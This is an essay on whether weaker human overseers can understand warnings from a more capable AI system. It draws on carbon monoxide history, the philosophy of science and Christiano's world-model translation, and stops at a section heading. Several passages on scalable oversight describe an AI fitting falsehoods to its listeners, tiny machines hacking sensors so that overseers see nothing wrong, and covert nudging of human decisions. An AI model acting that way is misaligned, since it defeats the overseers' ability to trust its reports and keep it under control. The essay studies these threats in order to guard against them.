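# Can a much weaker overseer understand a stronger system's warning?

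## The question, and what there is to understand in a warning

An AI system that outperforms people at some task may detect a danger that they have missed. Its finding helps only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it, such as the engineers who could stop a training run or the regulator who could take a chemical off the market. Here, an overseer is someone with that power, and a warning is a message telling overseers that some action or event will cause harm. The explanation behind a warning may use concepts that the overseers do not have. How much of the warning could they then understand, and what could they sensibly do about the rest? Philosophers of science, psychologists who study teaching and computer scientists who study the supervision of powerful AI have each worked on parts of this question.

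### One warning, taken apart

On a cold night in 1700, a family carries a pan of burning charcoal into a bedroom and shuts the door and windows. A visitor who knows modern chemistry warns them, "Leave the room. If you stay, you will be dead by morning. The charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, a gas that pushes oxygen out of your haemoglobin, the substance in blood that carries it. If you doubt me, hang a caged bird beside the pan, and it will die before you do."

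That message has four parts: an instruction (leave), a consequence (death by morning), a mechanism (carbon monoxide displaces oxygen from haemoglobin) and evidence (the bird). A listener who knows no chemistry can still fully understand the instruction and the consequence.

The family can understand almost none of the mechanism. *The History of Carbon Monoxide Intoxication* (Megas, Beier and Grieb, 2021) explains that incomplete burning produces a colourless, odourless, tasteless gas that binds to haemoglobin about 240 times more strongly than oxygen does. In 1700 nobody had isolated oxygen or named haemoglobin. The physician Jean-Baptiste van Helmont, who died in 1644, had coined the word "gas", but according to the Museo Galileo in Florence, he meant a spiritual carrier of the life plan that God had given to each thing. *Early developments of the helmontian concept of gas* recounts that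 English authors who did not want the rest of his system kept to older words such as "vapours" and "exhalations". Until Stephen Hales's work of 1727, people did not think of air as a chemical substance that could combine with solids and liquids. So the family lacks both the words and the idea that an air could join itself to blood. In *Two Memoirs on the Variation of Color in the Venous Blood*, the French physiologist Claude Bernard told the Academy of Sciences in 1858 that the oxide of carbon, as he called the gas, at once drives the oxygen out of the blood globules, and that the oxygen of the air cannot drive it out in turn.

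The family can do much better with the evidence. They can watch the bird die, and they can hang a second bird in a room without charcoal. This is checking, which means establishing that a claim is true by a procedure that need not show why it is true. The check relies on a premise the visitor has to supply, that whatever kills the bird will kill a person somewhat later. The choice of animal also matters. After an explosion at the Tylorstown colliery in Wales in 1896, the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed keeping birds or mice in mines as sentinels, according to Smithsonian Magazine. *Progress in State Medicine*, an 1898 column in the journal *The Hospital*, reported that mice react to the gas much sooner than men do, and that rats take twice as long as mice. The US Bureau of Mines later chose canaries after experiments showed they were more sensitive than mice, sparrows or pigeons.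 A family with a rat but no bird would still get a warning, but would have less time to act on it.

The visitor could also offer a cruder mechanism in words the family already knows, by saying that the charcoal gives off a vapour that stops the breath. People of the time did reach this idea. In *Denn wer den Schatz, das Schöne, heben will, bedarf der höchsten Kunst*, a note on a book of magic in Jena's university library, Kilian (2017) describes a medical student, a shepherd and a farmer who set out at Christmas 1715 to find buried treasure by conjuring a demon. On Christmas Day the shepherd and the farmer were dead and the student could only babble. The investigators and the court's physicians largely agreed on the cause, which Kilian calls by its modern name, carbon monoxide poisoning, though they could not explain the welts and swellings on all three men. In 1716 Friedrich Hoffmann, professor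 of medicine at Halle, published a treatise on the vapour of burning charcoal. He rejected the supernatural explanation of treasure-seekers' deaths and likened the effect of the vapour to strangling or drowning. The demon and the vapour explain the two deaths equally well, but they lead to different behaviour the next winter, because someone who blames the demon will give up conjuring and go on burning charcoal.

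### Understanding as something a person can do

Whether the family "understands" the warning depends on what counts as understanding. The least demanding test is whether they can repeat it, which a child can do by rote. They might also act on it by walking out, or predict consequences, such as what will happen to the cat asleep beside the pan. Or they might handle new cases that the visitor never mentioned, without the visitor there to ask. A transfer test checks this last ability, and only this test distinguishes the crude mechanism from the true one.

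Suppose the family thinks of the danger only as a choking vapour. They will correctly work out that opening a window helps and that burning coal or peat in a closed room is probably dangerous too. But when the charcoal burns down to embers that neither smoke nor smell, they are likely to conclude that the danger has passed. The embers still give off the gas, which has no smell. Or they might drag a sleeper into the yard, find him breathing, and go back to bed, reasoning from drowning that a man who has got his breath back is safe. If they knew that the gas binds to haemoglobin, they would realise he could still be in danger. Later work softened Bernard's claim that oxygen cannot displace the gas, but a typical adult still needs about five hours to clear half of it from the blood.

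Even a simple instruction can be carried out badly. In the disaster at the Snaefell mine, on the Isle of Man, thirty men were climbing down the ladders when they found it hard to breathe and turned back. They did what they would have done if told to leave, and as fast as they could. *Progress in State Medicine* summarises the official report, which found that nineteen died and that the younger men who exerted themselves most collapsed first. According to the report, more would have escaped had they climbed slowly, because exertion strained the heart and deeper, faster breathing took in more gas. Someone who understood these effects could have worked out in advance that climbing slowly was safer.

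How much the overseers need to understand therefore depends on how many new cases they will have to handle alone. The family can get through one night in one bedroom with just the instruction and some reason to believe it, but to stay safe every winter for the rest of their lives, they need to understand at least part of the mechanism.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something close to a transfer test. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research, as examiners question a doctoral candidate, without AI help. If the team failed, it would have to stop work on that piece until it could show that it understood it. The auditors would demand thorough knowledge of design and implementation but would not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour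 beyond what the industry generally knows. An articulate person can pass an oral examination by repetition, so the audit is a transfer test only if the examiner changes something and asks what would follow.

### Four obstacles

Overseers who say they cannot follow a warning may have met any of four obstacles, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish.

The explanation may be too long. The visitor might hand over ten thousand pages listing how many hours a sleeper would survive for every fuel, room size and window width. The family could read any one page, but not all of them before bedtime. More time, more readers or a sound way of checking samples would solve this problem.

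A concept may be missing, meaning that the overseers lack it now but might acquire it. People in 1700 lacked the modern concept of gas, for example. Missing concepts can be taught, and the time it took to discover them is a poor guide to how long teaching takes. In the more than two centuries between van Helmont's death and Bernard's memoir, people had to discover concepts that a schoolchild can now learn in a few lessons. Even a few lessons would take too long if a family had already lit the charcoal.

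A concept may instead be closed to a certain kind of mind, which could never learn it however it was taught. The family's dog can learn to leave the room on command, but it will never learn about haemoglobin. Philosophers disagree about whether any concepts are closed to people in the same way.

Or the overseers may not trust the sender. The family may understand every word but suspect that the visitor wants the house empty in order to rob it.

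The obstacles are easy to confuse because they can look the same to the overseer. Whether a concept is missing or closed, the overseer sees only that teaching has not worked yet, and no number of failed lessons proves that the next would fail too. Distrust is even harder to distinguish from the other obstacles, since a dishonest sender has good reason to claim that one of them is the problem. An honest visitor would have to tell the family "You would not understand" about haemoglobin, but a burglar could find it useful to say the same thing. The less of the mechanism the overseer can understand, the more it must rely on the evidence and the sender's reputation.

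### How the question arises for AI

Developers shape and control AI systems largely through human judgement: people rate a system's answers, approve its plans and read its code. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep it working when they no longer can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision also has to stay reliable when models know things that people do not, or are deliberately misleading them. Later work keeps the same core idea. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows the evaluator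 to be a weak machine. A warning is a hard case for any such method because the overseers have to decide whether to act on a claim they could not have reached themselves, and acting may require large sacrifices.

An older definition, which Bodkin and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, is about making good use of limited human attention while training a model. On that definition, the overseers could understand anything they had time to look at, so the obstacle is length. On Bowman and colleagues' definition, they may also lack the concepts. Bodkin and colleagues think overseers will fail because of length long before they fail for lack of concepts. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code coming in and fewer human review comments per line, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who now barely looks at raw code. Comments per line measure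 attention only roughly, but a decline in attention is plausible. This order may be specific to code, though, which AI systems write in languages that people designed, and it need not hold where a system has worked out its own concepts.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who writes about AI, took up that possibility in 2015 as the problem of alien concepts. He used the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory that a concept is a region in a space whose axes are qualities a mind can tell apart. "Blue", for example, is a region in a space with axes for hue, saturation and brightness. Learning a new region in a familiar space is fairly easy compared with adding an axis, as children do at about five, when they stop confusing the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. Sotala imagined an AI that starts with human concepts and then adds axes that people do not have. Suppose the inhabitants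 of a flat world draw a rectangle and forbid anyone to enter it. A system that discovers height must then decide how far up the ban extends, which the rule doesn't specify. Aeroplanes raised the same question about land ownership, and the law eventually decided that landowners' rights stopped at some height.

Sotala worried about how a mind that thinks in more dimensions than ours would apply human rules. A warning goes from such a mind to humans, and the same picture suggests what would be lost. A flat map can't show exactly where a danger is if it lies ten metres above the ground, but the system can still mark the spot beneath it. Overseers who avoid that spot will be safe, though they will also avoid many harmless places above and below the danger. Similarly, the rule "Never burn charcoal indoors" protects a family but also forbids burning a pan of charcoal under a good chimney, which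 would be harmless. How much a warning rules out unnecessarily depends on where the dangers lie. If there were a danger at some height above every spot on the map, the system would have to mark every spot, and overseers could not safely go anywhere.

Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues for a harder limit, in two forms. A decision is unexplainable if no explanation of it is both wholly accurate and comprehensible. It is incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any wholly accurate explanation of it. Read strictly, the two definitions mean nearly the same thing, but the first describes the sender's side and the second the receiver's. Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. A list of all hundred with their weights is exact but doesn't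 help anyone understand the decision. Naming only the two weightiest facts is clear but inexact, because the other 98 also counted and might have tipped the decision.

To show that some decisions must be like this, Yampolskiy treats explanation as compression. There are 2<sup>N</sup> strings of N binary digits and only 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string of that length without losing information. If a decision corresponds to a string that cannot be shortened, any complete account of it is as long as the model that produced it. The counting is correct, but it does not show that the dangers worth warning about are among the incompressible cases. It also applies only to explanations that lose no information, and a warning can leave out a lot and still be enough. "A vapour that stops the breath" omits nearly all the chemistry, but it tells the family enough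 to leave the bedroom.

Yampolskiy distinguishes explanations that are too long for a listener to survey from those that are too complex to understand, and the case for the second kind is weaker. Yampolskiy predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure how hard a concept is. Yampolskiy also compares people to simple automata, which cannot recognise some languages that more powerful machines can, but grants that people with unlimited time would not have this limit, so the argument is again about length. The paper's most useful observation is about trust. A parent asked where babies come from may tell a five-year-old about a seed and an egg, which is a simplification, or about a stork, which is a falsehood, and the child cannot tell which is which. Yampolskiy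 notes that an advanced AI could fit its falsehoods to each listener's limits.

Four kinds of work bear on whether a concept is missing or closed: philosophical arguments, formal models of translation between two agents' pictures of the world, experiments on animals, and studies of human learning, including attempts to teach people what stronger machines know. Formal results on checking, the AI-made proofs of 2026, and experiments with weaker judges bear on explanations that are too long and on senders that overseers cannot trust.

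## Philosophical arguments about concepts that cannot be conveyed

Philosophers give two reasons why one mind may be unable to convey some ideas to another. The first is that two theories can be incommensurable, meaning that the terms of one have no exact equivalents in the other, so nobody can translate certain claims without changing them. The second is that some concepts may be closed to people, meaning that human minds cannot grasp them. Incommensurability does not imply closure, since people often learn words that they cannot translate.

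### Phlogiston and the chemist's candle

In 1962, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both borrowed the word "incommensurable" from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn meant that rival schools of scientists apply different concepts and methods to different problems, so they always slightly misunderstand each other. Feyerabend meant that two theories can give their terms such different meanings that no prediction of one logically contradicts a prediction of the other. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn recalled that he had used the word more broadly than Feyerabend but made less sweeping claims about it.

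A standard example is phlogiston, a substance that most mid-eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. They thought air could absorb only a limited amount of it, which explained why a candle in a closed jar goes out. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated mercury oxide, a red powder, and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He reasoned that this gas held almost no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more than ordinary air, so he named it dephlogisticated air. Antoine Lavoisier in Paris decided that the same gas combines with whatever is burning, and named it oxygen. Translating "phlogiston" as "lack of oxygen" works for the stale air in the jar, but it fails where chemists used the word for hydrogen, as some did, because hydrogen is itself a substance.

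Suppose the visitor who warned the family about charcoal had to warn a phlogiston chemist in 1780. The chemist would probably take the message to mean that burning charcoal fills the air with phlogiston until nobody can breathe it. This reading gets the instruction and the consequence right, and a little of the mechanism. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that the phlogiston theory described part of the world's causal structure. The theory would correctly lead the chemist to open a window. But it also implies that air too full of phlogiston to breathe should put out a flame, so the chemist would expect a candle to show whether the room was safe, even though carbon monoxide can kill people in air where a candle still burns.

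Overseers who can't translate a theory may still find out that it is better than their own. Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable, and *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues that people can compare what two theories claim even when their terms do not share a meaning. The chemist could put a mouse and a candle in air from the bedroom. If the mouse died while the candle burned, the chemist could see evidence against the idea that one kind of bad air stops both, without knowing any of Lavoisier's chemistry, though an ingenious chemist might revise the idea to fit the result. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's similar account of the real dispute, in which the two theories at first fitted the evidence about equally well, but phlogiston chemists could not deal with the new evidence of the 1780s.

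Feyerabend thought that a rival theory could also draw attention to evidence that people would otherwise ignore. One of his examples was the jittering of tiny grains in water, which people had watched under microscopes for decades. Einstein assumed that water consists of moving molecules and calculated how far the grains should wander, so experimenters knew what to measure. A warning could similarly direct overseers to records of their own that they should recheck, even if they don't yet understand why those records matter.

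Kitcher also asked what Priestley meant by "dephlogisticated air", given that phlogiston does not exist. In a 1978 paper, Kitcher argued that what the phrase referred to varied from one use to the next. When Priestley reported how light his chest felt after breathing dephlogisticated air, the phrase referred to oxygen, because that was what he had breathed. When he used it to mean air without its phlogiston, it referred to nothing. It is hard to tell which uses are which, since Priestley usually had both the gas and the theory in mind.

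Chemists got round this in practice. *Reference, natural kinds and elements* argues that they named a gas to give other chemists practical access to it, and chose descriptions that would identify it as uniquely as they could. Readers could replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" almost exactly, even though "dephlogisticated" alone had no counterpart in Lavoisier's vocabulary. A system warning of something for which people have no concept could likewise tell them how to find or make a sample. "Whatever comes off the embers" would help the family more than "carbon monoxide". The method is less useful when nobody can produce a sample without causing the harm the system is warning about.

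### Could a warning be wholly untranslatable?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make sense of a stronger claim some writers have made: that other beings might have an entire way of thinking that no human language could express. To treat a stream of sounds as speech, listeners have to suppose that the speaker has beliefs and intentions. But they cannot work out detailed beliefs without knowing what the words mean, or what the words mean without knowing the beliefs. They can only start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, by the listeners' own standards, and then match sentences to circumstances. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", another kind of two-masted boat, the friend probably just uses the word differently. Listeners could not match sentences to circumstances in this way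 for a language that was "largely true but not translatable", so they would have no grounds for calling it a language.

Davidson considers the objection that English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replies by asking how the English speakers would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. Overseers would face the same question if they asked an AI of intermediate ability to explain a much stronger AI's warnings. They might get a clear explanation but be unable to tell whether it matched the original.

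The argument is mildly encouraging for warnings. Overseers who recognise a message as a warning have already interpreted much of it, and a system that had learned from human writing could phrase its message in a human language. Translation could still partly fail. Davidson argues that when other people seem to think differently, no general principle settles whether they hold different beliefs or use different concepts. The difference matters to overseers because they may need evidence if they hold a mistaken belief, but teaching if they lack a concept.

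Davidson also mentions in passing that he will neglect possible asymmetries between languages. The asymmetrical case is the important one for AI, since a stronger system might be able to express everything its overseers can and much more.

### Learning and trading

Davidson teased Kuhn for describing the science before a revolution so well in the language that came after it. Kuhn in effect answers in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, which he drafted in 1986, that a historian who makes sense of an old theory has learned its language, which is different from translating it. Someone who is fully bilingual can still find sentences in one language that have no equivalent in the other. Kuhn agreed that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything that people can say in another.

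Kuhn's main example is how students learn what "force", "mass" and "weight" mean in Newton's physics. They must already have words for objects, places, times and velocities. Teachers use almost no definitions. They show students several examples of each term, along with similar-looking cases where it does not apply, and the students learn the terms together with the laws that connect them. Many students arrive believing that a thrown ball moves under a force while a falling stone or a spinning top moves freely. In Newton's physics, all three are forced motions, and only steady motion in a straight line needs no force. Kuhn remembered that seeing a block of ice slide over a sheet of glass in a lecture had helped him give up the older idea.

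If a warning depends on several concepts the overseers lack, a glossary will not be enough and they will need a short course. Kuhn notes that teachers can describe their examples instead of staging them, so the overseers could learn from the example of a disaster without anyone causing one. They would still need time. Kuhn also assumed that people can learn any language, but he based this on human languages and human science, so it may not extend to concepts that only a machine has used.

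Overseers might also manage without learning the language. The historian Peter Galison studied how theorists, experimenters and the engineers who built their machines work together in physics. Each group kept its own traditions while coordinating its exchanges with the others, according to the summary of his account in *Boundary Work*, a page from Zurich's university of the arts (ZHdK). Galison called the setting for such exchanges a trading zone, by analogy with peoples who trade through a pidgin, a simplified language that neither side speaks at home. Two groups can agree on what counts as a good reading from a detector while disagreeing about what a particle is. In *Trading Zone*, Galison argues that science owes its strength and stability to this kind of disunity.

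A stronger system and its overseers could develop a pidgin for warnings, with a few agreed terms for how bad the harm is, how soon it will come and what to do, each tied to a test. But traders work out a pidgin over many exchanges, and they soon notice if the other side cheats. A first warning about a rare catastrophe allows no such practice, so the overseers would have to build the vocabulary beforehand, using small dangers they could confirm for themselves.

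### The case for closed concepts

The usual definition of closure comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. As Vlerick and Boudry (2017) report it in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, a type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. They explain that the limit must be complete, must hold in principle, however much time and money people spend, and must lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe does not count, because it is due to our location, and a cleverer being in the same place would do no better. McGinn believes that humans are closed in this way to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, although he thinks that a natural explanation exists.

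Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) offers a simpler example and uses it against Davidson. Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot learn Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. Nagel imagines a world where everyone is like that. Maxwell's equations would still be true there, although nobody could state or understand them. A philosopher in that world who argued that it makes no sense to speak of truths beyond everyone's understanding would be wrong, and we might be making the same mistake.

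Davidson could answer that we can translate what the nine-year-olds in Nagel's example say, so their way of thinking is not alien to ours. But they can't translate everything we say, and Davidson set that asymmetry aside. Nagel's example shows that the idea of closure is coherent.

The example does not show that anything is beyond human understanding. The nine-year-olds could also make good use of a warning. They would understand "Don't touch that wire, or it will kill you", and could watch what the wire does to a piece of meat. But they would struggle to work out which other objects in the building were dangerous.

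The most common argument that humans really are closed to something compares us with other species:

1. For every other kind of animal, there are truths that it can never grasp.
2. Humans are animals.
3. So there are truths that humans can never grasp.

Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggests that physics may require concepts that we are as unaware of as a monkey is of Darwinism. This argument generalises from other species to humans, and such generalisations can fail badly. For example, no other animal writes, but humans do. The argument is incomplete without some reason to think that humans resemble other animals in the respect that matters.

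The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human minds are closed to some truths, or "epistemically bounded" in his phrase. Vlerick (2014) sets out the argument in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. According to this argument, anything that learns must have a built-in structure, including the human mind. That structure limits which beliefs a mind can form, and a mind with such limits is closed to some truths. Fodor also held that nobody can learn a truly new basic concept, which would make the limits much tighter.

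Vlerick accepts the limits but denies that they imply closure, because different minds can represent the same thing in different ways. One creature might locate a point by two coordinates. Another, unable to think in coordinates, might divide the space into squares, then divide the right square into smaller squares, and so on, until it has located the point just as precisely. This shows that closure doesn't have to follow from the limits, but not that human ways of thinking can reach everything. A creature with only one coordinate would miss most of the space, and Vlerick grants that some things may be beyond us.

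### Universal explainers and universal computers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure outright. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any being can explain. He draws an analogy with numerals. Tally marks become useless for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions can express every whole number. Deutsch thinks that human thought made a similar jump and other animals' thought did not. If so, their limits are not evidence of ours. In his view, a stronger mind could be faster than ours or have more memory, but people can build machines to make up for both. He also compares belief in a realm beyond human explanation to belief in the supernatural. McGinn would object that an explanation can be natural and still be beyond human reach.

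The history of science gives Deutsch some support. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and might have concluded that creatures who evolved among slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. Human brains have changed little since, and physicists now work with both. But the history of science includes only problems that people solved or at least noticed. Any concepts closed to us would be missing from it, so a long run of successes is weaker evidence for Deutsch's view than it seems.

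A second argument for universality comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A person with enough time, pencil and paper can also carry out the steps of any program. If a stronger system's thinking is a program, a person could in principle carry out all of it. On this argument, the person could therefore understand whatever the system understands.

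The last step does not follow, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding what it produces. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word. A clerk could likewise work through the calculations of the AI that issued a warning. If the system performs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word and the clerk performs one a second, the first word will take about 32,000 years. At the end the clerk will have the same warning and understand it no better. Asked about a new case, the clerk could only start another calculation, and so would fail a transfer test. An old home computer is also universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, but it does not produce explanations.

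Deutsch's claim is therefore stronger than the one about computation and needs its own support. Boudry and colleagues are more cautious. They liken other animals to adding machines, which can do only what their makers built them to do, and raise the possibility that human thinking can be extended the way a universal computer can.

### Minds with tools, notation and colleagues

Their main reply to McGinn and Fodor is that both judge what the mind can understand without considering the tools it uses. Writing extends memory, mathematics lets people reason about things they cannot picture, and computers model a climate that no scientist could follow unaided. Vlerick points out that McGinn compares our intellectual limits with our inability to fly, yet people fly in aeroplanes. Groups can also understand more than individuals. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery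 of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say the scientific community does.

They also distinguish having an accurate theory of something from having an intuitive feel for that theory, which McGinn's definition treats as one ability. Mathematicians cannot picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but they can work out that it has 16 corners. Unlike the clerk, they can also handle a new case, such as working out that the five-dimensional version has 32. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that a head-spinning sense of mystery, which is most of McGinn's evidence, is not evidence that the true theory is out of reach. Overseers faced with a bewildering warning could likewise do without a mental picture if they could use the theory to predict what would happen next.

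A tool helps overseers with a warning only if they can rely on the tool. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns from his wife which things are red. He can sort them correctly only while she is there, and he would not notice if she lied. An AI could extend its overseers' minds in a similar way. If the AI that sent the warning also explains it, then saying that "the overseers and their tools" understand the warning may mean only that the AI understands it. A group has a milder version of this problem, since ten experts might each understand a tenth of the mechanism, and whoever has to order the shutdown must still trust nine of them.

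Boudry and colleagues expect that if human understanding has limits, reaching them will feel like wading into a swamp, where each step takes more effort, rather than hitting a wall. They ask anyone who claims that a problem is closed to human understanding to show that no possible combination of tools would ever help. Nobody can show this without knowing what tools people will invent, and nobody can show the opposite either, so the demand mostly decides who has the burden of proof. Whether a concept is permanently closed matters less to overseers with a deadline, because a concept that would take sixty years to learn might as well be closed if the harm is expected within days.

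### Must understanding come in small steps?

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, gives a more exact condition for human understanding. A person can understand a result only if they can break it into a chain of steps, each simple enough to take in as one thought. Li measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and each agent has a limit, B, on the complexity of a single step. A far stronger system would have a much higher limit. People could only run through as a process what the system grasped as a single piece of knowledge, much as the clerk does. If its result could not be broken down further, they could check that it worked but would never know why.

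Li bases the limit on physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. An agent with power *P* can therefore erase at most *P*/(*kT* ln 2) bits a second, and Li sets B at roughly this rate times the duration of one step. Li claims a proof in the abstract but postulates the limit in the argument. The physics restricts how many bits an agent can erase, which is different from how complex its thoughts are. For example, a very short program can erase any number of bits while computing the digits of pi for ever.

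The formula also gives an implausibly high limit for humans. For a 20-watt brain at body temperature, it gives about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. By this measure a person could take in some 400 million such models every second, so the heat that brains would give off isn't what stops people from understanding a neural network.

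Li's test for whether a result is reachable is also too weak to show that a person could understand it. Li counts a result as reachable if some chain of steps leads to it, with every step below the limit. Any finite text passes, because a person can copy it out one letter at a time. They might run out of memory or time, but only because of the text's length. Copying a text is not understanding it, so small steps are not sufficient. They may well be necessary in some looser sense, since people can hold only a few things in mind at once. But how much fits into one step depends on which concepts a person already has. "The gas binds to haemoglobin" is a single step for a doctor, but the family in 1700 would have needed a long course to understand it.

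The paper reports no experiment on human understanding. Its main evidence is a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the 37th move of the second game was a mistake, and later saw it as the turning point. The move is a good example of a machine finding something that people had missed, but it is weak evidence that people could not understand the reasons behind it, because experts changed their minds once they had seen how the game went. The stronger claim would need a result that people still could not understand after good teaching and plenty of time.

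## Formal models of translation between two world-models

A world-model is an agent's internal picture of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict what it will observe. Computer scientists have modelled an AI and its overseers as two agents with different world-models, and asked when one agent can state what it knows in the other's terms. These models help distinguish a system that lacks the words for a warning from one that has the words but says something else. They don't show whether any concept is beyond human understanding.

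### A map from one world-model to another

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a human world-model as four things, (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of histories the human can imagine, each a whole sequence of events. P gives the probability of each history. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos or instrument readings, and O gives the observation each history would produce. The AI has its own world-model, (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both watch the same screens, so they share Ω, but they may build their histories from different parts. For example, the AI may picture only particles that move together or apart where a person pictures three objects in a bag.

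To translate, the AI needs a map, c, that turns each history in S′ into a history in S. Suppose an overseer asks a question about an observation ω. For the intended answer, the system works out which of its own histories are likely given ω, applies c to them, and reads off the answer:

intended answer = Answer(question, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The system could instead give the answer that a perfectly logical human would infer from ω:

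human answer = Answer(question, P(s | O(s) = ω))

For example, overseers might watch a tank of poisonous gas through a pressure gauge whose needle points to "normal" but trembles slightly. Both models predict this reading on 1,000 days in every 100,000. In the human model, the trembling means nothing, and the tank is leaking on only one of those 1,000 days. The AI's model includes a deposit, unknown to the overseers, that forms on the sensor when gas escapes and makes the needle stick and tremble, so the tank is leaking on 900 of them. If the overseers ask whether the tank is leaking, the intended answer is "Yes, with 90% probability", and the human answer is "Almost certainly not". Counting readings would not show them which answer is right, because both models predict the same number. But the intended answer needs no concept the overseers lack, since c can turn "leak, with a deposit on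 the sensor" into "leak, with a faulty gauge".

### Bacteria, and what the map discards

Christiano illustrates what the map c loses with an AI that models bacteria and humans who have only the concept "sick". The map turns every arrangement of bacteria in Alice's body into "Alice is sick" or "Alice is well", and discards which bacteria she carries and where. To the humans, sickness then seems unpredictable. If they lacked even the concept "sick", Alice's cough would be noise too, although Christiano notes that real people could still suspect that something odd was causing it. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria that will never make her ill, c must classify her as either sick or well, and Christiano would prefer a system that described the complication.

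Suppose Alice coughs on Monday. In one history, her bacteria will infect Bob by Thursday if he visits, and in another they cannot spread. If the system translates only Monday, it describes both histories as "Alice is sick". If it translates the whole week, its descriptions differ, because the humans can describe Bob being sick on Thursday. The system can therefore warn them, "If Bob visits Alice today, he will be sick by Thursday." The humans learn what to avoid and what would happen otherwise, but not the mechanism. They would therefore fail a transfer test, such as working out whether Bob can safely drink from Alice's cup after she has gone home.

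### Christiano's argument from consequences

In a more alarming example, an AI plans to build tiny machines of a kind for which people have no concept. After translation the humans seem to be in control, but the machines could easily overpower them. Christiano first expected such cases to be a severe problem, then tentatively concluded that they probably were not. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

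1. People can say in their own terms what they most need to protect for now, such as their safety and their freedom to think things over.
2. An event that they cannot understand threatens those things only if it has effects that they can understand.
3. A system that can deliberately cause such effects, or prevent them, must have worked out something about them.
4. An honest system can report the effects without explaining what produces them.

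If the argument works, the system can warn people of the consequence even if they could never grasp the mechanism. The argument would then cover concepts that people can't learn as well as ones they don't yet have. Christiano assumes that the people are otherwise keeping pace with their AI.

The fourth step can fail if sensors are corrupted. The tiny machines might hack a camera so that everything looks fine, and a system that gives the human answer would then report that everything is fine. Christiano treats this as a separate, unsolved problem, because the overseers need an honest answer in words they already have. Better instruments may help, but if an AI builds sensors out of tiny machines, the overseers have to ask an AI what the readings mean.

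A harm may also come later than the date the question asks about. If the family with the charcoal asks whether everyone will be well in a minute, a truthful visitor may have to say yes. Christiano replies that a system that is causing or could prevent a distant harm must be reasoning about the distant future, at least in outline, and that overseers need an honest report of that reasoning. This reply works best for planned harm. A system might know that gas is filling the room without having calculated what the gas will do by morning. The overseers would then have to ask about many dates, which takes more computing but no new concepts.

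Tampering with people's own thinking is harder to deal with. Suppose the machines sit in people's brains and tip evenly balanced decisions towards making more paperclips. Christiano points out that the pattern would look strange even though no single decision would. Out of 1,000 such decisions, about 500 should favour paperclips by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 would be very hard to explain by luck. The system could report this bias without explaining the machines. If it did not, somebody would have to think of counting the decisions that favoured paperclips, and counting would not detect a single well-chosen nudge.

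Finally, people may not yet know everything that they value. Christiano would let their future selves decide. He argues that if they stay safe and keep thinking well, they will eventually learn about the tiny machines and everything else in the AI's model. Until then, the AI should keep their options open. I find this the least convincing of his replies, because some losses are permanent. A system cannot preserve everything, and choosing what to preserve may require concepts that people have not yet acquired.

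### The direct translator and the human simulator

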